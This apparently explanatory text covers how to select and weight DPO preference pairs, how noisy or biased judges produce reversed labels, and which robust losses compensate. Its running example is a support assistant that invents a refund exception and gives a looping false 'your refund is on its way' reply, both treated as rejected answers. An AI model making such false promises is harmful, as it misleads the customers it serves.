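Xiao and colleagues describe the lowest-scoring of five answers as a stand-in for the answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below. The difference hardly matters, because the table shows almost the same results for rejected answers one and two standard deviations below the mean. Using the lowest of five helps because it usually avoids garbled answers. If one answer in 100 is garbled, a set of 200 contains at least one 87% of the time, and a set of five only 5%.

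Most teams have little reason to sample 200 answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first five samples added 21 points, and the other 195 added at most 3 more. Those 195 answers would also take far more compute to score with a rubric judge that marks every criterion separately and repeats each marking than with a small reward model.

The experiment also shows that a fixed minimum gap can be stricter for some prompts than for others. For two prompts that Xiao and colleagues plotted, the standard deviations of the ArmoRM scores were 0.004 and 0.010. Measured in standard deviations, the same gap in points would be more than twice as large for the first prompt as for the second.

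### Pairing rules in three pipelines from 2026

Even so, developers mostly use fixed rules. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of openly documented Japanese models. A judge gave each answer one overall helpfulness score. The other two pipelines in the table, from Yu and colleagues and from Liu and Wang (whose scorer is called ReVeR), use a separate rubric for each prompt.

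| | Yu and colleagues | LLM-jp-4 | ReVeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | Several | 4 | 8 |
| Scoring | Marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion, median of three runs | One score from 1 to 10 | Average of two runs, scaled to 0–1 |
| Chosen answer | Full marks on the essential criteria, with at most one half mark; no repetition loops or mixed languages | The highest, if it scores above 6 | The highest that is complete |
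| Rejected answer | 0 on an essential criterion, or half marks on two | The lowest | The lowest |
| Minimum gap | A fixed value | 2 | More than 0.05 |
| Other limits | The four widest gaps per prompt; each answer in at most two pairs | The longer answer at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter | None |

For prompts about safety, the LLM-jp-4 developers scored answers from 1 to 5 and required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1 between the chosen and rejected answers. If several answers tied for the lowest score, they kept up to two of them as rejected answers. The rules left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

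The minimum gap in ReVeR, 0.05, is loose. ReVeR's rubrics contain hard rules, which an answer passes or fails, and principles, which the judge grades from 0 to 100. With three hard rules, breaking one lowers the score by 0.25, and a gap of 0.05 equals about 20 points in the average grade for principles. The minimum removed few prompts, since about 21,600 training prompts still produced about 20,400 pairs.

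There is little evidence for any one of these rules. The most useful comparison is from Yu and colleagues, whose model improved with pairs chosen by rubric and got worse with pairs chosen only by the outcome of each answer. With rubric pairs, accuracy rose from 84.10 to 85.95 on diagrams, from 82.32 to 83.02 on charts, and from 77.00 to 79.11 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. With outcome pairs, it fell to 78.53, 75.48 and 73.45 on the same three sets. But the comparison tested two whole filters, so it can't show how much the minimum gap or the limit of four pairs contributed. Liu and Wang used highest-against-lowest pairing with every scorer, so their results compare only the scorers. The LLM-jp-4 developers did not test their rule against another.

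### Matching the lengths

LLM-jp-4 uses a length limit because judges tend to favour long answers. If the chosen answers are mostly the longer ones, the policy can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. Liu and colleagues applied the limit only to the final answer and told the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning before it.

Limiting the length difference within each pair doesn't balance the dataset. If every chosen answer has 140 tokens and every rejected one has 100, all the pairs pass, but length still predicts the label perfectly. A team should also compare the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. It can then drop some pairs where the chosen answer is longer, or add pairs where it is shorter.

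The limit can also remove pairs that the team needs. For example, if the assistant's honest refusals average 40 tokens and its invented exceptions average 90 because they need more explanation, a ratio of 1.5 would remove most of the pairs about invented exceptions. The team could solve this by sampling more answers or writing corrections to get longer refusals.

Equal lengths are no guarantee of better training either, as Wang and colleagues found in their safety experiment.

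### Dividing the gap by the distance

Length is only one of the irrelevant ways in which two answers can differ. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that covers more of them. The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) divides the score gap by the distance between the answers:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the score gap and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the minimum number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two answers. A high value of the whole expression means that the answers differ a lot in quality but little in wording and log-probability.

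Huang and Goyal trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on datasets with different average DCRM. The correlation between average DCRM and the gain in length-controlled win rate was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. For two other tests of chat ability, the correlation with DCRM was 0.49 and 0.20. These correlations may overstate how useful DCRM is, because the datasets also differed in whether one model or two wrote each pair of answers, which itself affects training.

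A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took five answers to each prompt from a single model and paired them again, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest gap. The table gives the length-controlled win rates:

| Trained model | Source of the answers | Widest gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | The model itself | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | The model itself | 22.80 | 24.77 |
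| Gemma-2B-IT | The model itself | 27.03 | 28.08 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.49 | 17.42 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.43 | 21.73 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.96 | 26.71 |

The new pairs did better every time, though only negligibly for LLaMA-2's own answers. Huang and Goyal suspect those answers were already so similar that there was little to gain. For LLaMA-3.2's own answers, the new pairs had a 15% smaller score gap and an 18% smaller edit distance.

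The score gap is still essential. When the researchers removed it from the formula and picked the two closest answers, LLaMA-2's win rate was 14.81, not far above its 12.57 before training. It is less clear which measure of distance to use. Without the edit distance, the win rate rose to 24.04, but the score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, fell from 16.07 to 14.61.

Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in 200 pairs, to see what the pairs could teach. In the widest-gap pairs from LLaMA-3.2's own answers, only 43% of these differences both concerned a relevant quality, such as correctness, and favoured the chosen answer. The share was 45% in the highest-DCRM pairs, so even there more than half of the differences were stylistic or favoured the rejected answer.

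A team with rubric scores has to rescale them before using the formula. ArmoRM's gaps averaged about 0.04 for these pairs, and the numerator is nearly proportional to the gap when gaps are that small. With rubric scores out of 8, the numerator is 0.45 for a gap of 3 and 0.50 for a gap of 8, so the formula would mostly pick the closest pair. Dividing the scores by 8 first changes those values to 0.09 and 0.23.

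### Can pairs with a small gap be useful?

All the rules so far discard pairs with nearly equal scores. In UltraFeedback, this would discard a large share of the pairs, since the two ratings differ by less than 1 in about half of them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such pairs are useful with a different loss function.

Pang and colleagues' first experiment supports the usual view. They drew 5,000 pairs each from the parts of UltraFeedback with small, medium and large score gaps, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did. They suspect the cause is likelihood collapse, which they say is common when the two answers are very similar.

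They then trained the model in two stages. It learned from the wide-gap pairs first, with DPO. For the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, they dropped the rejected answers and used the chosen ones as ordinary example answers. (Pang and colleagues call this MixDPO, a name that another 2026 paper uses for a different method.) The results for Llama-3-8B were mixed:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
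|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 10.19 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| DPO, then example answers | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 5 points, but the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 5.14 to 7.67, and the Arena-Hard score barely changed.

The results are sensitive to the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues raised it to 1, which moved 18,653 pairs out of DPO, the length-controlled win rate fell to 6.48. A cut-off of 1.5 moved 30,653 pairs and gave a win rate of 3.80, hardly better than no training. Many pairs with a gap between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore seem to have been more useful in DPO than as example answers. This supports a low minimum gap better than the headline result does, because that result mainly shows that good answers are worth imitating. Chosen answers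 from wide-gap pairs might have worked just as well in the second stage.

### Six answers to the refund request

To see how the rules differ in practice, suppose that the shop has six answers to the headphones customer. The judge has marked them against the rubric with one essential criterion, about promises, and a maximum score of 8:

| | Answer | Promises (3) | Date (2) | Remedy (2) | Acknowledgement (1) | Score | Tokens |
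|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses kindly, compares the dates, offers store credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| B | Refuses curtly, gives only the 30-day limit, offers store credit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 35 |
| C | Offers store credit and says nothing else | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| D | Like A, but adds that first-time buyers can have a refund after all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 95 |
| E | The logged reply with the invented exception | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 60 |
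| F | Repeats "your refund is on its way" until it hits the length limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

For the rules of Yu and colleagues, assume a minimum gap of 2, and take the pairs from the widest gap downwards, skipping any answer that is already in two pairs. For DCRM, assume that A and D are 25 edits apart, A and E 70, and A and F 290, with log-probability differences of 6, 12 and 150, and that no other pair scores higher than these. The table shows the pairs that remain, with the chosen answer first:

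| Rule | All six answers | Without F |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | A–F | A–E |
| Highest against the lowest of five random answers | A–F (5 times in 6) or A–E | A–E |
| Yu and colleagues | A–F, B–F, A–E, B–E | A–E, A–D, B–E |
| LLM-jp-4, with the scores rescaled to 10 | None | A–E |
| ReVeR, with the scores rescaled to 1 | A–F | A–E |
| Highest DCRM | A–D | A–D |

Most of the results in the first column depend on the broken answer F. It has the lowest score, so every rule that favors wide gaps selects it. But the model rarely writes such an answer and would learn little from avoiding it, as Rao and colleagues found with their most severe inserted errors. The repetition check in Yu and colleagues' rules applies only to the chosen answer, so it misses F. The length limit in LLM-jp-4 does catch F, but the rule compares only the highest and lowest answers, so it discards the whole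 prompt. Taking the lowest of five answers offers no protection when there are only six. The rule based on standard deviations doesn't help either. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so the answers closest to two standard deviations above and below the mean are again A and F. A team with few samples should remove broken answers from both the chosen and rejected candidates before applying any of these rules.

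D differs from A only in the invented exception, but the rules that maximise the gap select E instead, which also fails to mention store credit. DCRM pairs A with D because they share most of their wording. Separate samples are seldom this similar, but correcting D would produce a pair like this one.

C and D have the same score, so if small gaps are allowed, a stray half mark could make D the chosen answer. The two-stage method of Pang and colleagues would then use D as an example answer, and the assistant would learn to invent the exception. Requiring full marks on the essential criterion for every chosen answer prevents this, whatever the size of the gap.

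### Why the findings seem to conflict

Xiao and colleagues found that the widest gap can hurt, while all three pipelines from 2026 look for wide gaps. The number of samples explains most of this difference. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest are on average 2.1 standard deviations apart among four answers, 2.8 among eight and 5.5 among 200. The best pairing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 4 standard deviations apart. A team that samples four or eight answers will therefore rarely get a gap wide enough to do harm.

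The problem can return if the shop takes its rejected answers from the lowest-scoring traces in a production log of 100,000. Each prompt has only one logged answer, but the shop is still selecting from the whole log. Sampling new answers to each prompt shows how unusual the logged one is. If eight new answers score between 5 and 8 and the logged one scores 0, someone should read the logged answer before it goes into a pair.

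The scorers also differ. ArmoRM gives finely graded scores, so among 200 answers there is always one close to any target score. A rubric with four criteria gives only a few different totals and many ties, and a gap of 3 can come from one serious failure or several minor ones. The difference in scorers may help explain a second conflict. Hardly any of Xiao and colleagues' 84 models did worse than the model it started from, and the largest drop was from 17.63 to 17.47. Yu and colleagues' model lost more than 5 points when trained on outcome pairs. An outcome label ignores everything except the final answer, so the rejected answer may have contained better reasoning than the chosen one. The tests also differed, since AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences and Yu and colleagues counted correct answers to questions about images.

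Training settings may matter too. Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, the exception in their results, with $\beta=0.1$ and the other three models with $\beta=0.01$. The higher value might have limited the damage from outliers, but they didn't try both values on the same model. LLM-jp-4 used $\beta=0.5$. Changing the loss did not remove the problem. SimPO's developers reported a score of 53.7 for their method, which uses no reference model, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the highest and lowest of five answers. Xiao and colleagues got 44.6 with the same method and model when they used the highest and lowest of 400.

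None of these experiments used production logs. Most of the evidence on gaps comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, general research prompts and tests in which a language model judges chat answers. The finding most likely to carry over to a support team is that the quality of the chosen answer matters at least as much as the width of the gap. The best values for the minimum gap and the length ratio will depend on the judge, and the shop can compare two or three settings on late-refund requests held out of training.

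## What do noisy scores do to the pairs and to the trained model?

A judge's error affects training only if it changes which answers the team pairs or which answer in a pair the team marks as chosen. The worst outcome is a reversed pair, in which the rejected answer is the better one. A simple statistical model shows how often random error produces reversed pairs.

### How much of a score gap is real?

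Suppose each answer to a prompt has a true quality $t$, and the judge's score is $s=t+e$, where $e$ is random error. Let $t$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1. Then half the variance in scores is noise, close to the 45% that Yagubyan measured on closely matched answers.

For two answers, the observed gap $D$ is the true gap $G=t_1-t_2$ plus the difference between the errors, $e_1-e_2$. Both parts have a variance of 2. Since they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of what the team observes:

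$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid D]=\frac{D}{2}.$$

Around this average, the true gap still varies with a standard deviation of 1, because its remaining variance is $(2\times 2)/(2+2)=1$. The pair is reversed if $G$ is below zero, so

$$P(\text{reversed}\mid D)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table gives the results for pairs drawn at random:

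| Observed gap | Expected true gap | Reversed, at exactly this gap | Reversed, at this gap or wider | Share of random pairs with this gap or wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 15% | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 8% | 32% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 1% | 5% |

A minimum gap therefore works well against random error. Setting it to 2 cuts the share of reversed pairs from 25% to 8%, but it also discards two thirds of the data.

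Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers takes fewer resources. If eight answers have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, the highest and lowest are on average 2.85 standard deviations apart, a gap of about 4.0. The average difference in quality is only 2.0. The other half of the gap comes from scoring errors, which on average raise the top score and lower the bottom one by equal amounts. Still, the lower-scoring answer is actually better in only about 4% of these pairs.

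A team can measure this exaggeration by scoring the selected pairs again. The new errors are independent of the selection, so the average gap in the example would fall from 4.0 to 2.0. The ratio of the new gap to the old one estimates the fraction of the original gap that persists when the pairs are rescored.

### What averaging changes, and what it doesn't

Averaging three runs divides the error variance by 3, so three quarters of an observed gap reflects a real difference in quality, up from half. The share of reversed pairs falls from 31% to 14% at an observed gap of 1, and from 16% to 2% at a gap of 2. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of eight answers differ by 2.5 in quality, and fewer than 1% of these pairs are reversed.

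Scoring eight answers three times each takes 24 calls to the judge. The team could instead use those calls to score 24 answers once each, which does slightly better in this model, with an average quality difference of 2.75 and about the same share of reversed pairs. But the team would have to generate three times as many answers, and a larger set is more likely to contain the garbled outliers that hurt training in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. With logged answers, the team can't add more, so only repeated scoring applies.

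Neither helps with systematic error. Suppose the honest reply to the headphones customer is 1 point better than the invented exception, but the judge consistently overrates long, warm replies, which adds 1.5 points to the invented exception's score. On average, the judge then scores the wrong reply 0.5 points higher. Random error sometimes reverses that order, so with one run the judge picks the wrong reply 64% of the time. Averaging reduces the random error, so the judge picks the wrong reply more often, 73% of the time with three runs and 96% with 25.

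Scoring the selected pairs again wouldn't reveal this either, because the bias repeats. A minimum gap also doesn't protect against it, since a strong bias produces wide gaps.

### Why a reversed pair pulls harder later in training

The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so a reversed pair gets more weight than a correct one once the policy has learned the right order. If the policy favours honest replies over invented exceptions by a margin of 2, a correct pair of this kind has a weight of 0.12 and a reversed one 0.88, so one reversed pair offsets about seven correct ones.

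If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of similar pairs is reversed, the two forces balance when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)=\varepsilon\,\sigma(m),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

When 4% of pairs are reversed, learning stops at a margin of 3.2, and when 25% are reversed, it stops at 1.1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this effect in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, using a small simulation with a single comparison in which the better answer should always have won. After training with the ordinary loss, the model favoured the better answer with a probability of about 80% when 20% of the labels were flipped, and about 60% when 40% were flipped.

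A large model trained on varied prompts can also lower its loss by memorising the reversed pairs one by one, learning that an exception was fine for this customer with these headphones. The high weight on such pairs encourages memorisation.

### Language models trained on flipped labels

Two studies measured the damage by flipping a known share of labels at random in public preference datasets. Wang and colleagues trained small models on dialogues and on summaries of forum posts, and had GPT-5 compare the results with the same model before preference training. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, used dialogues and UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini comparing the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the DPO-trained model won:

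| Study, model and data | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 85.4 | 80.4 | | 69.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | | 56.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 75.4 | 68.2 | | 58.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | | 54.5 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, dialogues | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
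| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered performance by 2 to 9 points. Flipping two fifths lowered it by about 5 points in one study and 16 to 19 in the other. The studies differ in models, judges and comparison answers, so it isn't clear why the drop from flipping two fifths varies so much. In the first study, 50% means no improvement over the starting model, so Qwen lost most of its gain on summaries.

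A larger model lost a similar amount. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SimPO, which uses no reference model. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.1% to 25.1%.

The first column doesn't represent clean data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an error-detection tool, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's dialogues (the source of the dialogues in the table) and 48% in SHP. A flag is not proof of an error, and the highest figures are probably too high. If 39% of the dialogue labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all the labels at random would leave 48% wrong, which is almost the same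 as choosing labels by coin toss, yet the models in the table still learned a good deal from dialogue data with 40% of the labels flipped.

These results suggest that random judge error is manageable for a team that pairs the best and worst of several fresh answers. The model above predicts that about 4% of those pairs will be reversed, far below the lowest rate in these experiments. However, the experiments flipped pairs at random, while a judge's mistakes on a support log usually follow a pattern. If the judge mislabels only 4% of all pairs but most of the pairs about invented exceptions, the average rate is a poor guide to what the assistant will learn about refunds.

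### When random pairs matched top-ranked ones

*Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of pair selection under a poor judge. The researchers trained models to outline organs on chest X-rays and heart scans. The first X-ray model was trained on only two images with correct outlines. For each new image, the researchers generated 32 candidate outlines by varying the model's prediction. The judge was another model, trained on three images in its weak version and six in its strong one. It drew its own outline and scored each candidate by its overlap with that outline, which is the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either.

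The researchers then formed DPO pairs in four ways. The table gives the results on X-rays with the weak judge. The peak is the overlap with the correct outlines on test images at the best point in training, and the late average covers the last six rounds on validation images:

| Chosen outline | Rejected outline | Peak | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | The model's current prediction | 0.599 | 0.503 |
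| Top-ranked | A random lower-ranked one | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| Top-ranked | The first one that scores lower by a minimum gap | 0.604 | 0.582 |
| Random | A random lower-ranked one | 0.608 | 0.594 |

Before DPO, the model's overlap was 0.558. The differences between the peaks are too small to matter with only three repetitions. The late averages differ more, and the most aggressive selection left the model worse than it was before DPO. Requiring a minimum gap helped, but random pairs did best.

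Random pairs did not always do better. With the strong judge, they did worse than pairs with a top-ranked chosen outline, both at the peak (0.673 against 0.696) and in the late average (0.642 against 0.679). On heart scans with a better starting model, random pairs had a much lower late average even with the weak judge (0.568 against 0.645).

Purely random judge error can't easily explain the result on X-rays. In the model above, 25% of random pairs are reversed, while a top-ranked answer seldom loses its place to a worse one, so random pairs should do worse. But a judge trained on three images repeats the same kind of mistake, and the candidate it ranks first is the one that best fits that mistake. Kalisch and colleagues suggest that random selection helped by covering more kinds of pairs and relying less on the judge's top choice.

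They also measured how strongly the reversed pairs affected the model. For each one, they multiplied the true loss in overlap by the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. The average of this product rose during ordinary DPO training, which fits the explanation from the gradient. To correct this, they divided each pair's log-probabilities by the size of the region where the two outlines differ, so that pairs with large differences no longer dominated. This raised the peak to 0.631 and the late average to 0.619. Training only on the judge's top-ranked outline, without a rejected one, also beat DPO, with a peak of 0.623 and a late average of 0.607.

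Few of the details carry over to support logs, because the models were small image networks, the researchers created most of the candidates artificially, and the pairs changed as the model changed. Two language-model answers differ in many more ways than two outlines of a lung. The finding most likely to carry over is that a wide score gap is worth seeking only if the judge is good. A team that doubts its judge can train one small model on the pairs with the widest gaps and another on random pairs with a minimum gap, then compare them on cases that people have labelled.

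### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several methods leave the wrong labels in the data and change the loss instead. Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the label swapped. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two losses that assume a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier proposal, mixes the two possibilities:

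$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the second term and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the labels really are wrong at the rate $\varepsilon$, the average of the rDPO loss over correct and flipped labels equals the DPO loss with correct labels. The cDPO loss doesn't have this property.

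Wang and colleagues propose a third loss, UDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the observed label if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same expression and rejected it as a biased estimate of the DPO loss. Nishimori and colleagues use the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-m)$, which doesn't require an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Its values at $m$ and $-m$ add to 1, so random flips shrink the differences between policies without changing which policy is best.

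The weight that each loss gives a pair in the gradient shows how the methods differ. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the weights are:

| Loss | Margin −4 | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| UDPO | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With cDPO, the weight turns negative once the margin passes 1.4, which keeps the policy from becoming overconfident in any label. But if a fifth of the labels are wrong, cDPO also lowers the policy's confidence in the right answer to 68%, compared with 80% under DPO. rDPO adds 0.33 to every pair's weight. Because correct pairs outnumber reversed ones, this addition offsets the effect of the reversed pairs over many similar pairs. However, a single reversed pair has a stronger effect than under DPO. UDPO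 and the sigmoid loss give little weight to pairs that the policy ranks strongly against the label, whether the label is wrong or the pair is just hard.

The experiments disagree about rDPO. The table shows the win rates after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, with Wang and colleagues' Llama model in the first two columns:

| Loss | Wang and colleagues, dialogues | Wang and colleagues, summaries | Nishimori and colleagues, dialogues | Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback |
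|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.8 | 56.1 | 79.6 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 70.9 | 57.0 | 79.7 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 55.2 |
| UDPO | 85.6 | 77.2 | | |
| Sigmoid | | | 82.1 | 60.7 |

rDPO made no difference in the second study, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the exact rate of added flips. It also made almost no difference with Kalisch and colleagues' weak judge. Wang and colleagues saw large gains, but much of the gain appeared even without added flips. On summaries with the original labels, rDPO won 85.9% of comparisons and DPO won 72.2%. The original labels may have contained many errors, or rDPO's extra push may have moved the policy further from its starting point, as a lower $\beta$ would. Wang and colleagues tuned each method's settings, while Nishimori and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ throughout. In both studies, cDPO was no real improvement on DPO.

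UDPO and the sigmoid loss did better than DPO in every setting where their developers tested them. On UltraFeedback without added flips, UDPO raised the win rate from 65.4 to 74.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.3 to 60.6 for Qwen-3-8B. Neither study used a judge's real mistakes.

### One error rate for all pairs

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. This assumption doesn't hold for judge scores. In the model above, a label has a 31% chance of being wrong at a gap of 1 and a 2% chance at a gap of 4. Nishimori and colleagues list the same problem among their limitations, since people mislabel similar answers more often than very different ones.

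UDPO is more flexible because Wang and colleagues' derivation works pair by pair, so each pair can have its own rate. In theory, a single rate also works if it is at least as high as every pair's true rate. A team with rubric scores could estimate each pair's rate from its score gap, as $\Phi(-D/2)$ or the equivalent for the judge's measured noise. None of the experiments above tested this.

All the methods need the true rate of wrong labels to stay below 50%, and systematic error can push it higher. In the example of the judge that likes warm replies, 64% of the labels on the affected pairs are wrong with one judge run and 96% with 25. No loss can recover the correct preference for the honest reply from such labels.

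Cho and colleagues tested patterned errors by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues, with labels flipped according to answer length so that shorter answers appeared better. They measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly. One of the methods they tested was Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced to reduce the influence of unreliable pairs. It handled random flips well, but did worse than ordinary DPO when the flips depended on length and affected at least 20% of the pairs. This is probably because Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that fit what the policy has learned, so once the policy has learned to prefer short answers, the method treats correct labels as errors.

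Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO, slightly shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, then gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply. It outperformed the other methods with both kinds of flips. With 20% random flips on Mistral-7B, its lead over Dr. DPO was only 0.4 points (27.8 against 27.4), less than the variation between repeated runs without flips. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns each pair's weight during training.

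### Does it help to weight pairs by reliability?

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives reason to doubt that giving more weight to reliable comparisons helps to predict preferences. Li tested this on six preference datasets, using more than ten signs of how reliable a comparison might be, such as the annotator's command of English or the number of people who had reviewed it. On four datasets, even the best sign changed the average log-loss (the penalty for giving a low probability to the actual preference) by no more than 0.0002. The results table marks weighting as harmful on the other two, UltraFeedback and an older set from Chatbot Arena, although the text describes all six as showing no effect.

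This doesn't rule out weighting in preference training, because Li measured predictions and didn't train a language model on the pairs, and none of the best signals was a score gap from a rubric. But a plausible sign of reliability can turn out to be useless, so a team should compare any weighting scheme with equal weights before adopting it.

Li found that it helps to know how reliable each judge is, but mainly argues against discarding weak judges. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the team can reverse its verdicts. The measured benefits call for caution, however. On one benchmark, calibration raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9% while hardly changing the order of the scores, and such an adjustment shouldn't be able to raise accuracy that much. One possible explanation is that the better answer had the same label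 in nearly every test pair, so the calibration could learn to give that label every time.

### Letting the judge abstain

Instead of correcting doubtful labels, a team can leave them out. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a way to do this with a limit on the error rate. The judge compares the two answers twice, in both orders. If it prefers answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.8 when A comes second, the average is a fairly confident 0.85. If the two figures are 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, close to a toss-up. The method turns the average $\bar p$ into an uncertainty score,

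$$u=-\big[\bar p\log\bar p+(1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p)\big],$$

which is highest at $\bar p=0.5$. The judge gives a verdict only when $u$ is below a threshold.

The team needs human-labelled comparisons to set the threshold. For a target error rate $\alpha$, each correct verdict that the judge would give counts $-\alpha$ and each wrong one counts $1-\alpha$. The threshold is the highest one at which the total is $-1$ or less. With a 10% target, for example, 200 accepted verdicts may include at most 19 errors, since $181\times(-0.1)+19\times 0.9=-1$.

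On three benchmarks with human labels and a target error rate of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods with the same target. Badshah and colleagues excluded ties and didn't use the verdicts for training.

A judge that scores one answer at a time doesn't produce $\bar p$, but the threshold rule works with other measures of uncertainty. A team could use the score gap, treating a narrow gap as uncertain. It could then use the rule to set a minimum gap that matches a chosen error rate, instead of guessing one.

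The guarantee holds only if the labelled comparisons and the new ones come from the same source, so it no longer applies if a team sets the threshold on random pairs and then uses it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The limit is also an average over all accepted pairs. With a 10% limit, the judge could still be wrong about most late refunds if they are a small part of the data. If the judge mostly abstains on late refunds, the dataset will lose the cases the shop wanted to fix unless people label them.

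### Which pairs should people check?

People can check only a small share of the pairs, and which pairs they should check depends on what the team wants to estimate. For the overall error rate, the team needs a random sample of the pairs it will train on. If a reviewer finds 16 reversed pairs among 200, the estimated rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 13%. The same sample may contain only ten pairs about late refunds, too few for a reliable error rate, so an important prompt class needs its own sample.

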